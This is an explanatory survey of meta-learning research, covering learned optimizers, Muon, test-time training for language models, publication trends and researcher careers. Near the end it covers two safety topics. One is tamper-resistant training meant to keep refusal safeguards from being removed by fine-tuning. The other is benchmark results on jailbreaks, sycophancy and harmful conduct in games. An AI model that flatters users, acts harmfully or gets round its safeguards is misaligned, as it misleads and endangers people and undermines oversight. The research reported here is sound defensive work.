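Muon first attracted attention by setting speed records for training small models. According to the PyPI page *Muon opimizer*, it cut the time to reach 94% accuracy on a standard image dataset from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds, and made training a model like the smallest GPT-2 1.35 times as fast as the previous record. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then adapted it for large models. *MuonAll* (2025) describes Moonshot's test model, which has 16 billion weights, uses 3 billion of them at a time, and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to the forum post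 *First instalment the Muon Optimizer tutorial series*, Moonshot also used a variant for a model with a trillion weights. PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, now includes Muon, and *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that it is increasingly used in language model pretraining.

Muon also requires extra computation at scale. *Dion* (2025) cites an estimate that it would add only 0.5% to the computation of a training run like that of Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights. But the paper notes that this estimate assumes no duplicated work, which existing software for spreading Muon across many chips cannot avoid.

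### Learned optimizers on a small budget

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), working at the Mila institute in Montreal and elsewhere, asked how much of the 4,000 TPU-months used to train VeLO was necessary. In *Celo*, they trained an optimizer in 24 hours on a single graphics card, using only four tasks. Each task was to train a network with one hidden layer of 32 units on an ordinary image dataset shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

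Rescaling the network's weights added variety to the four tasks. The optimizer updates stored weights $v$, while the network uses $w=\tau v$, where $\tau$ is a random number between 0.001 and 1,000. The network initially computes the same function. But if $\tau$ is 10, the optimizer receives gradients ten times as large and has to change $v$ only a tenth as much for the same effect. An optimizer that has only learned the right step size for one scale will fail at the others.

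Celo was trained in two stages. The update rule was learned first, then frozen while an LSTM was trained to set the overall step size from the loss and how far the run had progressed.

Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo on 17 new tasks and divided the final loss of the best tuned Adam run by Celo's, so Adam scores 1 by definition. They then averaged the middle half of these scores. Celo scored 1.20, compared with 0.89 when they trained both parts together and 0.99 without the step-size component. A smaller version of VeLO that they trained on the same four tasks scored about 1.0.

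These test runs lasted only 2,000 steps, and the transformers tested were tiny. In their next paper, the researchers wrote that Celo did not generalise to large tasks because it learned the step-size schedule along with the update rule.

For that paper, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, therefore dropped the learned schedule and let the user choose the step size, as with Adam. They also normalised the network's output for each weight matrix by dividing it by its root mean square:

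$$\Delta\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(\Delta^2)}}$$

Outputs of (0.3, −0.4) and (30, −40) both become (0.85, −1.13), so the network determines only the relative sizes and signs of the changes. If an unfamiliar model causes it to produce outputs a hundred times too large, the excess no longer affects the changes.

In tests on a language model with 30 million weights, normalising lowered the validation loss from 3.96 to 3.81. Without the random rescaling of weights, the loss was 4.42. The full version of Celo2 also borrows two hand-designed parts from Muon. It makes the learned update approximately orthogonal and uses Adam for some weights, such as word embeddings.

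Outer training took 4.5 GPU-hours, again on 8 by 8 images. Moudgil and colleagues then used Celo2 to train a 1.3-billion-weight model with the design of a smaller GPT-3, about a million times larger than the networks in Celo2's outer training. The run was stable and ended with a lower loss than AdamW (Adam with a term that gradually shrinks the weights). The AdamW settings came partly from larger searches in earlier work. Celo2 also did better than VeLO.

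Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps on a 50,000-step ImageNet run, which was 25 times as long as any run in Celo2's outer training. It roughly matched AdamW on three Atari games, where VeLO stagnated. Orthogonalising made Celo2 about 1.3 times as slow as Adam, though the slowdown varies by task. It also needs more memory because it keeps more running averages for each weight.

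The compute needed for outer training kept falling. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimizer that needed 0.87 GPU-hours of outer training and could then train 85 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as in its largest training task. Tuning AdamW for one image task in that study took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours. A learned optimizer that needs so little outer training can save that much compute by avoiding one round of tuning, whereas VeLO needed years of use by many people to make up for its outer training.

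### The comparison with Muon

A learned optimizer now has to be compared with Muon as well as AdamW, because Muon often beats AdamW too. Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 with Muon only on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. With its standard settings, Celo2 ended at a validation loss of 3.368, slightly worse than Muon's 3.356. When they scaled its updates the same way as Muon's, the two effectively tied, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon.

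The only difference between the two optimizers in this last comparison was that Muon orthogonalises the momentum, while Celo2 orthogonalises the output of its learned network. The learned part therefore added almost nothing to the final result, although Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run. Much of Celo2's lead over AdamW on the larger model may also have come from the hand-designed orthogonal updates. But the learned rule has some value without them, since a version with neither orthogonal updates nor Adam also trained the GPT-2 model stably.

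Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the outer training with ELO, a method described in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. They observed that outer training usually restarts every run from random weights, so it spends most of its time on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. ELO saves the state of a run at its lowest loss, just before progress stalls or reverses, and starts 80% of later runs from a saved state.

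On its own this made outer training unstable, because an untrained optimizer fails badly in the later stages. ELO therefore starts by imitating an expert, a hand-designed optimizer, and gradually shifts to the real objective:

$$L_{\text{outer}}=(1-a)\,L_{\text{imitation}}+a\,L_{\text{task}}$$

where $a$ rises from 0 to 1 over the course of outer training. The imitation loss penalises differences in the direction of the update and in its size separately. The best expert for Celo2 turned out to be Muon.

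Outer training took less than 7 GPU-hours. The resulting optimizer, ELO-Celo2, had a lower validation loss than Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights and about 10 billion tokens of text, Muon had the lowest loss, but ELO-Celo2 was better than Celo2 and AdamW. In an ImageNet comparison that did not include Muon, ELO-Celo2 trained a vision transformer to 76.4% accuracy, Celo2 to 75.9% and AdamW to 74.0%.

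| Optimizer | Outer training | Largest language model in tests | Compared with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | about 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion weights, unstable | Not compared |
| Celo | 24 GPU-hours | Tiny models only | Not compared |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion weights, stable | Near tie at 124 million |
| ELO-Celo2 | under 7 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion weights, stable | Ahead at 30 and 124 million, behind at 1.3 billion |

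The change of leader between 124 million and 1.3 billion weights is a bad sign for learned optimizers, because the larger size is closer to practical use. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their optimizers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggested outer training on larger tasks and setting up networks so that the best step size stays similar as models grow, but had not tried either at scale.

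A model with 1.3 billion weights is still far smaller than frontier models. Celo2's run at that size took roughly 12,000 steps and used about 13 billion tokens, half the usual recommendation. The Llama 3 run took about a million steps on 15.6 trillion tokens. Earlier learned optimizers have worked well up to some model size or training length and then failed, so stability over 12,000 steps is weak evidence of stability over a million. Celo2's language experiments also used 32-bit precision to keep rounding errors from confusing the results, while large runs usually use lower precision to save memory and time. Celo2 was stable at 16 bits in an ImageNet test, but the researchers left a proper study for later.

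### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Meta-learning has had clearer success with learning the loss than with learning the optimizer, which turns the loss's gradients into weight updates. Designing the loss is hard in reinforcement learning, because the agent gets only occasional rewards and has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve credit. Researchers have spent decades devising rules for this.

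In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had discovered a reinforcement learning rule by machine. A network receives a record of an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for updating the agent's behaviour and predictions. The researchers trained this network on the experience of many agents in many environments, adjusting it to increase the reward the agents earned. They left the meaning of some predictions unspecified so that this outer training could find useful quantities for the agents to predict.

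The discovered rule beat all existing rules on the Atari benchmark, a standard set of 57 video games. It also outperformed several leading hand-designed algorithms on benchmarks that were not drawn from the tasks used in outer training. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than VeLOdrome provided.

One reason for the difference may be that each game environment takes little compute, so researchers can run many of them at close to the size they care about. Learned optimizers for language models have to work at a million times the size used in outer training, and their main competitor, Muon, was designed and refined on language models.

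## Language models that update their weights as they read

Test-time training runs gradient descent while a model is in use, on the input it is currently handling. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a language model, TTT-E2E, which takes gradient steps on a text as it reads. As in MAML, an outer loop trains the model's starting weights to work well after those steps.

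Tandon and colleagues wanted to handle long texts with less computation. Full attention, the standard kind, compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text before it. Recurrent networks avoid this with a memory of fixed size, but they make poorer use of long texts. The researchers proposed compressing the text into the model's weights, much as pretraining compresses its training data.

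### The inner update and the outer loss

Let $W_0$ be the weights at the start of a text, and let $\ell_t(W)$ be the loss of a model with weights $W$ when it predicts token $t$. After reading that token, the model takes a gradient step:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This needs no labels, because the text itself supplies the right answer to each prediction.

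Researchers had long done the same with ordinary language models, under the name dynamic evaluation. Ordinary training chooses the starting weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}}(W_0)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_0)$$

This scores every token with the starting weights, although the weights will have changed by the time the model reaches most of them. TTT-E2E instead minimises the loss of the model as it changes:

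$$\mathcal{L}(W_0)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

For a text of two tokens, the naive version's training loss is $\ell_1(W_0)+\ell_2(W_0)$. TTT-E2E replaces the second term with $\ell_2\big(W_0-\eta\nabla\ell_1(W_0)\big)$, which is low only if the model predicts the second token well after a gradient step on the first. Minimising this loss requires differentiating through that gradient step, as in MAML.

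### A toy model without attention

Tandon and colleagues removed every attention layer from a small transformer to isolate the effect of the outer loop. The resulting model predicts each token only from the one before it. If a story introduces a character called Marta Ruiz, then the next time "Marta" appears, the model can only predict the surname that most often followed "Marta" in its training data. But if it took a gradient step when it first read "Ruiz", its updated weights make "Ruiz" more likely.

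The test used texts of 128 tokens. When the toy model started from naively trained weights, the gradient steps improved its predictions only slightly. When it started from weights trained by the outer loop, it did almost as well as a transformer with full attention, and its predictions kept improving as it read. Both versions had the same design and kind of update, so the difference came from the starting weights.

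### Results with 3 billion weights

Taking a step after every token is slow, because the steps have to run one after another, and unstable, because one odd token can distort the weights. The full version of TTT-E2E therefore takes one step per batch of about 1,000 tokens. The weights cannot yet contain anything from the current batch, so the model also uses sliding-window attention over roughly the most recent 8,000 tokens.

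The update steps change only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and only in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. In a 24-block network, updating one or three blocks was not enough for the model to keep up with full attention as texts got longer. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve brought no clear further gain.

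The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues pretrained them on web text in sequences of 8,000 tokens, then fine-tuned them on books in sequences of up to 128,000. As the texts got longer, TTT-E2E kept the same small lead over full attention at predicting the next token, while two leading recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed the text 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

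Most of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention comes from tokens early in the text. The lead is already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any gradient step, when the two models perform the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that full attention needs weights that suit every position in a long text, whereas TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the first batch, because later steps will adjust them. Sliding-window attention without these steps had the highest loss of all the methods at 128,000 tokens, so the steps keep the model from falling behind on long texts, even though they do not account for its lead.

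Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, found the opposite pattern with a related method. Their transformer pauses after each stretch of text and goes over it again to refine the stored keys and values, without changing any weights. It predicted worse than an ordinary transformer in the first stretch and better later. On unfamiliar code, a model with one extra pass reached the ordinary model's loss with less than half as much preceding text. Because the advantage grew as the model read, it is clearer evidence of learning from the text than an advantage present from the start would be.

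How TTT-E2E would compare with full attention at the size of today's leading models is also uncertain. Its lead shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights and then nearly levelled off. Tandon and colleagues expect it to hold in large training runs, but the largest model they tested had 3 billion weights.

### Slower training and poor recall

The main drawback of TTT-E2E is its training time. On sequences of 8,000 tokens, it took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention, partly because the standard fast software for attention does not support gradients through gradients. At 128,000 tokens it trained 1.2 times as fast as full attention, but most pretraining uses short sequences. Tandon and colleagues suggested writing custom software, or starting from an ordinary pretrained transformer and adding the outer loop only at the end, but they had not tried either.

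The other weakness is exact recall. In one test, the model has to retrieve a pass-key hidden somewhere in a long text:

| Length of text | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| Sliding window, no gradient steps | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Share of the text inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

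TTT-E2E's accuracy closely follows the last row, which is the window's length divided by the text's length. The model evidently found the pass-key when it was still inside the window and almost never otherwise, so the gradient steps preserved the gist of the text but not details like the pass-key. That makes TTT-E2E a poor choice for finding one clause in a long contract.

Later methods have addressed both problems. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) also trains on the next token, but avoids sending full gradients through every adapted layer to save computation. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the step size and momentum for each token. In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, the method stayed above 90% on a pass-key test with texts eight times as long as those used in training. Poor recall may therefore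 be a problem with TTT-E2E rather than with test-time training in general.

### Ordinary text as the supply of tasks

Tandon and colleagues regard MAML as perhaps the closest earlier work on learning to learn, and say it differs from their method, TTT-E2E, mainly in its problem setting. MAML's inner loop learns from a whole dataset, so its outer loop needs a large collection of datasets, whereas TTT-E2E's inner loop learns from a single sequence of text, so its outer loop can use any large collection of text.

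This largely removes the shortage of tasks that Levine described as a limit on meta-learning. Meta-learning and pretraining also no longer need different data. TTT-E2E is pretrained on web text like other language models, but with a different loss. Long sequences are harder to find, though. The researchers discarded web documents shorter than 8,000 tokens, and used books for the longest texts because most web documents of that length were low quality.

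### Test-time training from an ordinary start

Test-time training can also work without an outer loop. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani et al., 2024) applied it to ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Language models did badly on these puzzles when given only the examples in the prompt.

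The researchers began with a language model that they had fine-tuned in the ordinary way on other, synthetic puzzles. For each test puzzle they then did the following:

1. Hold out one of the example pairs and treat the rest as the examples for solving it. Repeat with each pair in turn.
2. Make more such tasks by flipping and rotating the grids, swapping their colours and reordering the examples, up to 250 in all.
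3. Train a small LoRA adapter on these tasks, with the model's other weights frozen.
4. Solve several transformed versions of the real puzzle, and let the resulting answers vote.
5. Discard the adapter before the next puzzle.

The first step builds episodes, each with a support set and one query, from a single few-shot task. Training on each pair separately, without the other pairs as context, reduced the number of solved puzzles by 38%, and leaving out the transformations reduced it by 55%.

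On 80 puzzles, test-time training raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights from 5% to 29%. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53.0% on the full public validation set, and 61.9%, about the average human score, when combined with a method that writes programs. The gain was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult language tasks, where accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. According to MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, a query that normally takes less than a minute could take five or ten minutes with test-time training.

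Entrants in the annual ARC competition kept using the technique. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry solved 24% of a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, for $0.20 per puzzle. It built on a 2024 entry that used test-time training, and added a large amount of synthetic data. More recent work applies per-input training to long documents. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found that selecting the right passages to train on is important.

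### Learning from wrong answers

The method in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) allows a direct comparison between ordinary and meta-learned starting weights. The goal was for a model to combine several attempts at a maths problem into a better solution. A majority vote fails if most attempts are wrong, and a prompt that contains all the attempts is long and full of errors.

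In TTT-Consolidate, the inner loop trains a LoRA adapter to predict the text of attempts at a question, and the model then answers the question without seeing them. The outer loop uses solutions written by much stronger models to adjust the adapter's starting weights so that the model produces a good solution after the inner loop's training. Unlike in TTT-E2E, the two loops have different aims, since the inner loop imitates attempts that may be wrong and the outer loop rewards a correct answer.

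The following scores are for a model with 1.7 billion weights on four sets of problems, when all eight attempts were wrong:

| | AIME 2026 | Apex 2025 | ArXivMath | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained start, with gradient steps | 5.0% | 0% | 10.8% | 3.8% |
| Meta-learned start, no gradient steps | 16.7% | 0% | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| Meta-learned start, with gradient steps | 26.7% | 16.7% | 23.6% | 18.2% |

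Neither part did well alone. The sets are small (Apex has only 12 problems), but the gap between the untrained and meta-learned starts was even larger for a model with 4 billion weights. The strong models' solutions alone do not explain the result either. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to write those solutions with the attempts in its prompt, it averaged 3.2% over ten benchmarks, compared with 23.6% for TTT-Consolidate.

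The practical benefit is less certain. When all the attempts were wrong, the same model scored 4.9 points higher by ignoring them and reasoning at length about the problem than it did with TTT-Consolidate. When up to three of the attempts could be correct, TTT-Consolidate was ahead by about 7 points. It needed about 6 GB more memory than methods that put the attempts in the prompt, but it was faster than the best of them.

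Akyürek and colleagues could manage without an outer loop because they had correct examples of the task they wanted to solve, and minutes to train on many variants of them. By contrast, TTT-Consolidate trains for about two seconds on solutions that may all be wrong, and TTT-E2E takes a single step on each batch of text. A meta-learned start seems to matter most when adaptation is brief or its training signal differs from the real goal.

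### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

An outer loop can also make a model harder to adapt. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which easily removes ordinary safeguards such as training to refuse dangerous requests. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated such fine-tuning in the inner loop and used the outer loop to find weights whose safeguards would survive it. They used the same approximation as first-order MAML, but sought a starting point far from what an attacker wants rather than one close to good solutions for many tasks. The safeguards withstood most of the attacks in the researchers' own tests, but the model lost some general ability. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that tamper-resistant training has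 generally proved much less durable in outside tests than its developers reported. They also conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal harder.

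## Where the papers, the teaching and the researchers went

The papers that introduced TTT-E2E, TabPFN and the Adaptive Agent all describe a form of meta-learning, but none has the term in its title. The GPT-3 paper has "few-shot" in its title, although OpenAI never trained the model on episodes. Counting titles to see whether the field shrank would therefore miss some of its strongest recent work and include some of the work that displaced it.

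### The available counts

Nobody seems to have published a reliable yearly count of meta-learning and few-shot papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading general conferences on machine learning. Most of the partial figures come from ICLR, which makes every submission public along with the keywords its authors chose.

González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, collected 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024. The keyword "meta-learning" appeared 301 times and the unhyphenated "meta learning" another 121 times, together about 1.7% of submissions. "Few-shot learning" appeared 218 times and "in-context learning" 105 times. When the researchers assigned each paper to one topic, only 275 ended up under meta-learning, because papers that fitted several topics went to the rarer one. These figures are eight-year totals, so they don't show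 whether there was a rise or a fall.

Lists of the most common keywords for single years appear to show a fall. In Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2020 Venue Overview*, "meta-learning" is the sixth most common keyword. It is missing from the top eight in the same site's *ICLR 2021 Venue Overview* and *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview*. But a keyword just outside the top eight could have almost as many papers as the eighth, or exactly as many if the two tied:

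| Year | Submissions | Papers with the eighth keyword | Papers with "meta-learning" | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,594 | 36 | 40 | 1.5% |
| 2021 | 3,014 | 43 | 43 at most | 1.4% at most |
| 2024 | 7,304 | 112 | 112 at most | 1.5% at most |

The share in 2024 could therefore be close to the share in 2020, or close to zero. (The lists also treat "deep learning" and "Deep Learning" as different keywords, so the 40 papers from 2020 are probably an undercount.)

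The best evidence of a relative decline covers a single year. According to *Visualize ICLR 2023 OpenReview Data*, "meta-learning" fell from 22nd to 29th among ICLR keywords between 2022 and 2023, and "few-shot learning" fell from 27th to 35th, while "large language model" rose from 208th to 32nd. Submissions grew from 3,407 to 4,966 over the same period, so the number of meta-learning papers may still have increased.

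Growth of this kind complicates any comparison over time. According to the counts in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 3,665 papers for their main programmes in 2020 and 12,391 in 2025. A topic with the same number of papers in both years would have lost 70% of its share, even if no researcher had left it. Meta-learning is not among the study's 20 leading topics, but the study ranks topics by recent growth as well as volume, and gives no yearly figures for meta-learning.

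### When the vocabulary changes

"Deep learning" fell from 19% to 11% of ICLR papers' keywords between 2018 and 2020, though the field itself was hardly in decline. *Trends and fads in machine learning*, which reports these figures, suggests that authors stop using a keyword when it becomes too obvious to mention.

Much of the work on meta-learning now goes by other names. Some papers use the old and new terms together, such as *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), whose subtitle is "A Generalization Theory for Meta-Learning". Most papers on in-context learning, test-time training or adaptation don't mention meta-learning in their titles.

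Gwern Branwen's online bibliography, the *'meta-learning' directory*, includes papers on in-context learning and on models that memorise at test time, but also OpenAI's announcement of Deep Research, a product that writes reports from web searches. A definition that broad would cover most current research on language models, so using it would overstate how much work is meta-learning.

Even for a popular topic, the number of papers counted can change about threefold with the definition. Khanbayov and Kurban found 3,720 papers in 2025 with a keyword containing "language model", but only about 1,296 under the single label "large language models". *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) instead searched the text of papers for mentions of language models. It found them in 35% of papers at one leading language conference in 2020 and in 84% at another in late 2023. This approach would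 work badly for meta-learning, since a paper may mention MAML only to say that it used something else.

A reliable count of meta-learning papers would need a fixed definition of the term, and people or models to check abstracts against it. A definition that required an outer loop, for example, would include TTT-E2E but exclude a study of prompt wording. A count for ICLR could use González-Márquez and Kobak's collection, which now has 55,906 submissions and runs up to the 2026 conference. That count would still leave out journals, where the older literature continues. *A review of few-shot image classification* (2025), for instance, appeared in *Neurocomputing* with "meta-learning" among its keywords.

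Workshops are a rougher guide to researchers' interests. NeurIPS held workshops on meta-learning in 2020 and 2022. The 2020 programme included a talk by Laenen and Bertinetto on their case against episodes, so the criticism was part of the field's own discussions. For December 2026, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops in three cities. None of the 48 in Sydney has "meta-learning" in its title, though two concern continual learning (learning new things over time without forgetting old ones). The Sydney workshop on "Meta Agents" is about AI agents that manage other agents. One workshop in Paris is about adapting robot models after their main training.

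### What participants said

Eleni Triantafillou, who had led the work on Meta-Dataset, gave a talk at NeurIPS 2022 called *The Role of Meta-learning for Few-shot Learning*. In the abstract, she wrote that meta-learning had produced many influential few-shot methods, but that recent progress had come from simpler transfer learning. She also mentioned the suggestion that few-shot learning might simply emerge in large models, and she called the role of meta-learning "evolving". She helped organise that year's NeurIPS workshop on meta-learning.

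Chelsea Finn, the first author of the MAML paper, discussed robots in a November 2022 interview, and the AI company Imbue published highlights as *Chelsea Finn, Stanford* (2022). In them, she worried that robots learn skills tied to one scene and one set of objects, and that the world changes after training. Meta-learning was meant to solve these problems, but the remedy she stressed was "to use as much real data as we can", because that had worked in the rest of machine learning. She doubted that language models would help with low-level motor control, since nobody writes down how to tie a shoe in that much detail.

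Her emphasis had changed since the 2019 tutorial, in which she and Levine used robotics as an example of a field where nobody can collect a large dataset for every task. The two positions are compatible because one large dataset can cover many tasks. The highlights don't mention meta-learning, but that is only weak evidence that she had lost interest in it.

Jacob Beck and Risto Vuorio, two doctoral students at Oxford, discussed their survey of meta-reinforcement learning on the podcast TalkRL. When the host compared MAML to a foundation model (a large pretrained model) for one specific setting, they agreed that the motivation was similar but said the mechanics differ. They said that MAML was very hard to use in reinforcement learning and had become more popular for few-shot classification. They were unsure whether it was still an important baseline. They also said that the categories they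 first invented for their survey did not fit the literature.

Lydia Nottingham looked for meta-learning at NeurIPS 2025 and described the results in a blog post, *why don’t we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?* Most of the applications she found were narrow, such as mapping the visual cortex, planning motion and optimising functions that take a lot of resources to evaluate. She also found some theoretical papers and a few papers that she considered exciting, including one on learning better system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model. She remarked that since GPT-3, researchers had "backed down" from using the name "meta-learning" and had begun to study the subject in many more ways.

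She had expected to see meta-learning applied to reinforcement learning for language models, where a long attempt at a task may end in a single yes or no, which teaches the model very little. She found no such work and concluded that the AI companies must be doing it in private. As support, she quoted an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, declined to explain how machines might learn as quickly as people do, but he did not name meta-learning. The companies may well be working on it, but the lack of papers could also mean that nobody has made the idea work, or that researchers have published it under another name.

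### How a 2026 course teaches the subject

C.M. Downey taught meta-learning in spring 2026 as part of a University of Rochester course on machine learning with limited data, after lectures on transfer learning and in-context learning. The meta-learning lecture covers episodes, prototypical networks and MAML in detail. Downey presents meta-learning as the "purpose-built" way to learn from a few examples and in-context learning as the one that emerged by itself.

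The lecture distinguishes new classes from new tasks. A network that learns five new bird species is still classifying images, but switching from image classification to medical diagnosis is a new task. Downey points out that the N-way K-shot test measures only how well a model learns new classes, though the literature often treats the two as the same. Prototypical networks suit new classes because their embedding still applies, but new tasks may need a more flexible method.

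Downey also discusses FLAN, a language model that Google fine-tuned on many tasks written as instructions. The training had no episodes or inner loop, but Google tested FLAN the way meta-learning researchers test their models, on kinds of task it had not trained on. Downey takes this as a sign that scale and varied tasks can replace episodic training, which probably matters most when both are scarce.

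The practical advice for someone with a single small dataset is to fine-tune a pretrained model. Meta-learning makes sense for someone who has many related tasks to train on and can expect new ones to share their structure. Downey's examples are drug discovery, personalisation, robotics and languages with little text, which is close to the list Finn and Levine gave in 2019.

Downey acknowledges that the pretrained baselines are strong but blames the benchmarks, arguing that methods have saturated them. Saturation can only be part of the explanation, because in Dumoulin and colleagues' comparison the pretrained model's lead was larger on the more varied tests from outside the few-shot literature. The results on tabular data better support Downey's other claim, that meta-learning still wins on data other than text when there is a natural supply of tasks.

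When Downey's students read a new meta-learning paper, they have to ask, among other things, how the method compares with pretraining and fine-tuning. The criticisms of 2019 are therefore being taught in at least one course, though a single lecture cannot show how universities in general teach the subject.

### Where some of the researchers went

A profile of Chelsea Finn by HAI, Stanford's AI institute, describes her as an assistant professor and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for robots. Her stated aim is to help robots and other agents develop broad intelligence through learning and interaction. The profile lists meta-learning as one of several methods she developed for that purpose, so she could change methods and still work on the same subject.

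Oriol Vinyals, first author on the matching-networks paper, later helped lead the development of Google's Gemini models. Luke Metz and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who both worked on VeLO, moved to companies that build frontier models. Others stayed closer to meta-learning and applied it to other problems. For example, Samuel Müller, who had a paper at the 2022 workshop, co-created TabPFN.

These careers suggest that experience in meta-learning remained useful after the benchmarks lost their importance. People who had trained VeLO knew how to run very large experiments and why long training runs become unstable, which is useful knowledge at a company that trains large models. But the employers may have valued other things instead, such as general ability, reputation or earlier work at Google.

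The careers of a few famous researchers are also weak evidence of how everyone else fared. González-Márquez and Kobak found that Finn was one of the 18 most frequent submitters to ICLR between 2017 and 2024, with 80 papers and an acceptance rate of 46%, compared with 31% overall. Someone with that record would probably have done well whatever happened to MAML. AI companies were also hiring quickly in these years, from many specialities. A doctoral student who had spent four years raising scores on miniImageNet may have had a much harder time, and would not appear in a list like this one.

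To find out what usually happened, someone would have to follow everyone who published on meta-learning in a year such as 2019 and compare them with people who published on other topics that year. The ICLR collection could help, but it includes unique author identifiers only from 2021, so a researcher would have to trace authors from the peak years by name.

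## Measuring which safety properties improve with scale

Few-shot image classification became more accurate when engineers trained larger networks on more data, even without any few-shot method. Alignment researchers want to know which safety problems will shrink in the same way, because those may not need special effort. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this by comparing dozens of open language models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. The title is their term for presenting a gain in general ability as progress in safety.

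### From a table of scores to a correlation

Their method has three steps:

1. Test every model on 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The results form a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale each column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that all benchmarks start out equal.
2. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Its weights $v_j$, whose squares add up to 1, are the table's first principal component. The capability score of model $i$ is then $c_i=\sum_j B_{ij}v_j$.
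3. Rank the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, oriented so that higher means safer. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

With two positively correlated ability benchmarks, both weights are 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on the first and half of one on the second gets a capability score of 1.06. For the last step, when no models tie, the formula is

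$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order in both rankings except that the top two swap places, $\rho$ is 0.9, or 90%. If the order reverses completely, it is −100%.

The capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in ability scores among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have had only pretraining. Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety scores with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models.

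For comparison, they noted that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%, and that two of the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. They counted correlations below 40% as low.

### What rose and fell with ability in 2024

These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | Meaning of a higher score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
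|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | More correct answers about long passages | 89% | 92% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Fewer successful attempts to get round safeguards | −31% | −15% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text adventure games | −50% | −32% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's own opinion | −67% | −67% |
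| WMDP, biosecurity part | Less knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% | −91% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capability. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, tend to follow capability, while tests of what a model is inclined to do, such as MACHIAVELLI, may not. But they warned against relying on any such distinction without measuring, because plausible arguments had often failed to predict the results. For instance, ANLI, a set of reasoning questions written to fool earlier language models, had a correlation of 82%, but the correlations for jailbreaks, which are also designed to make a model fail, were negative.

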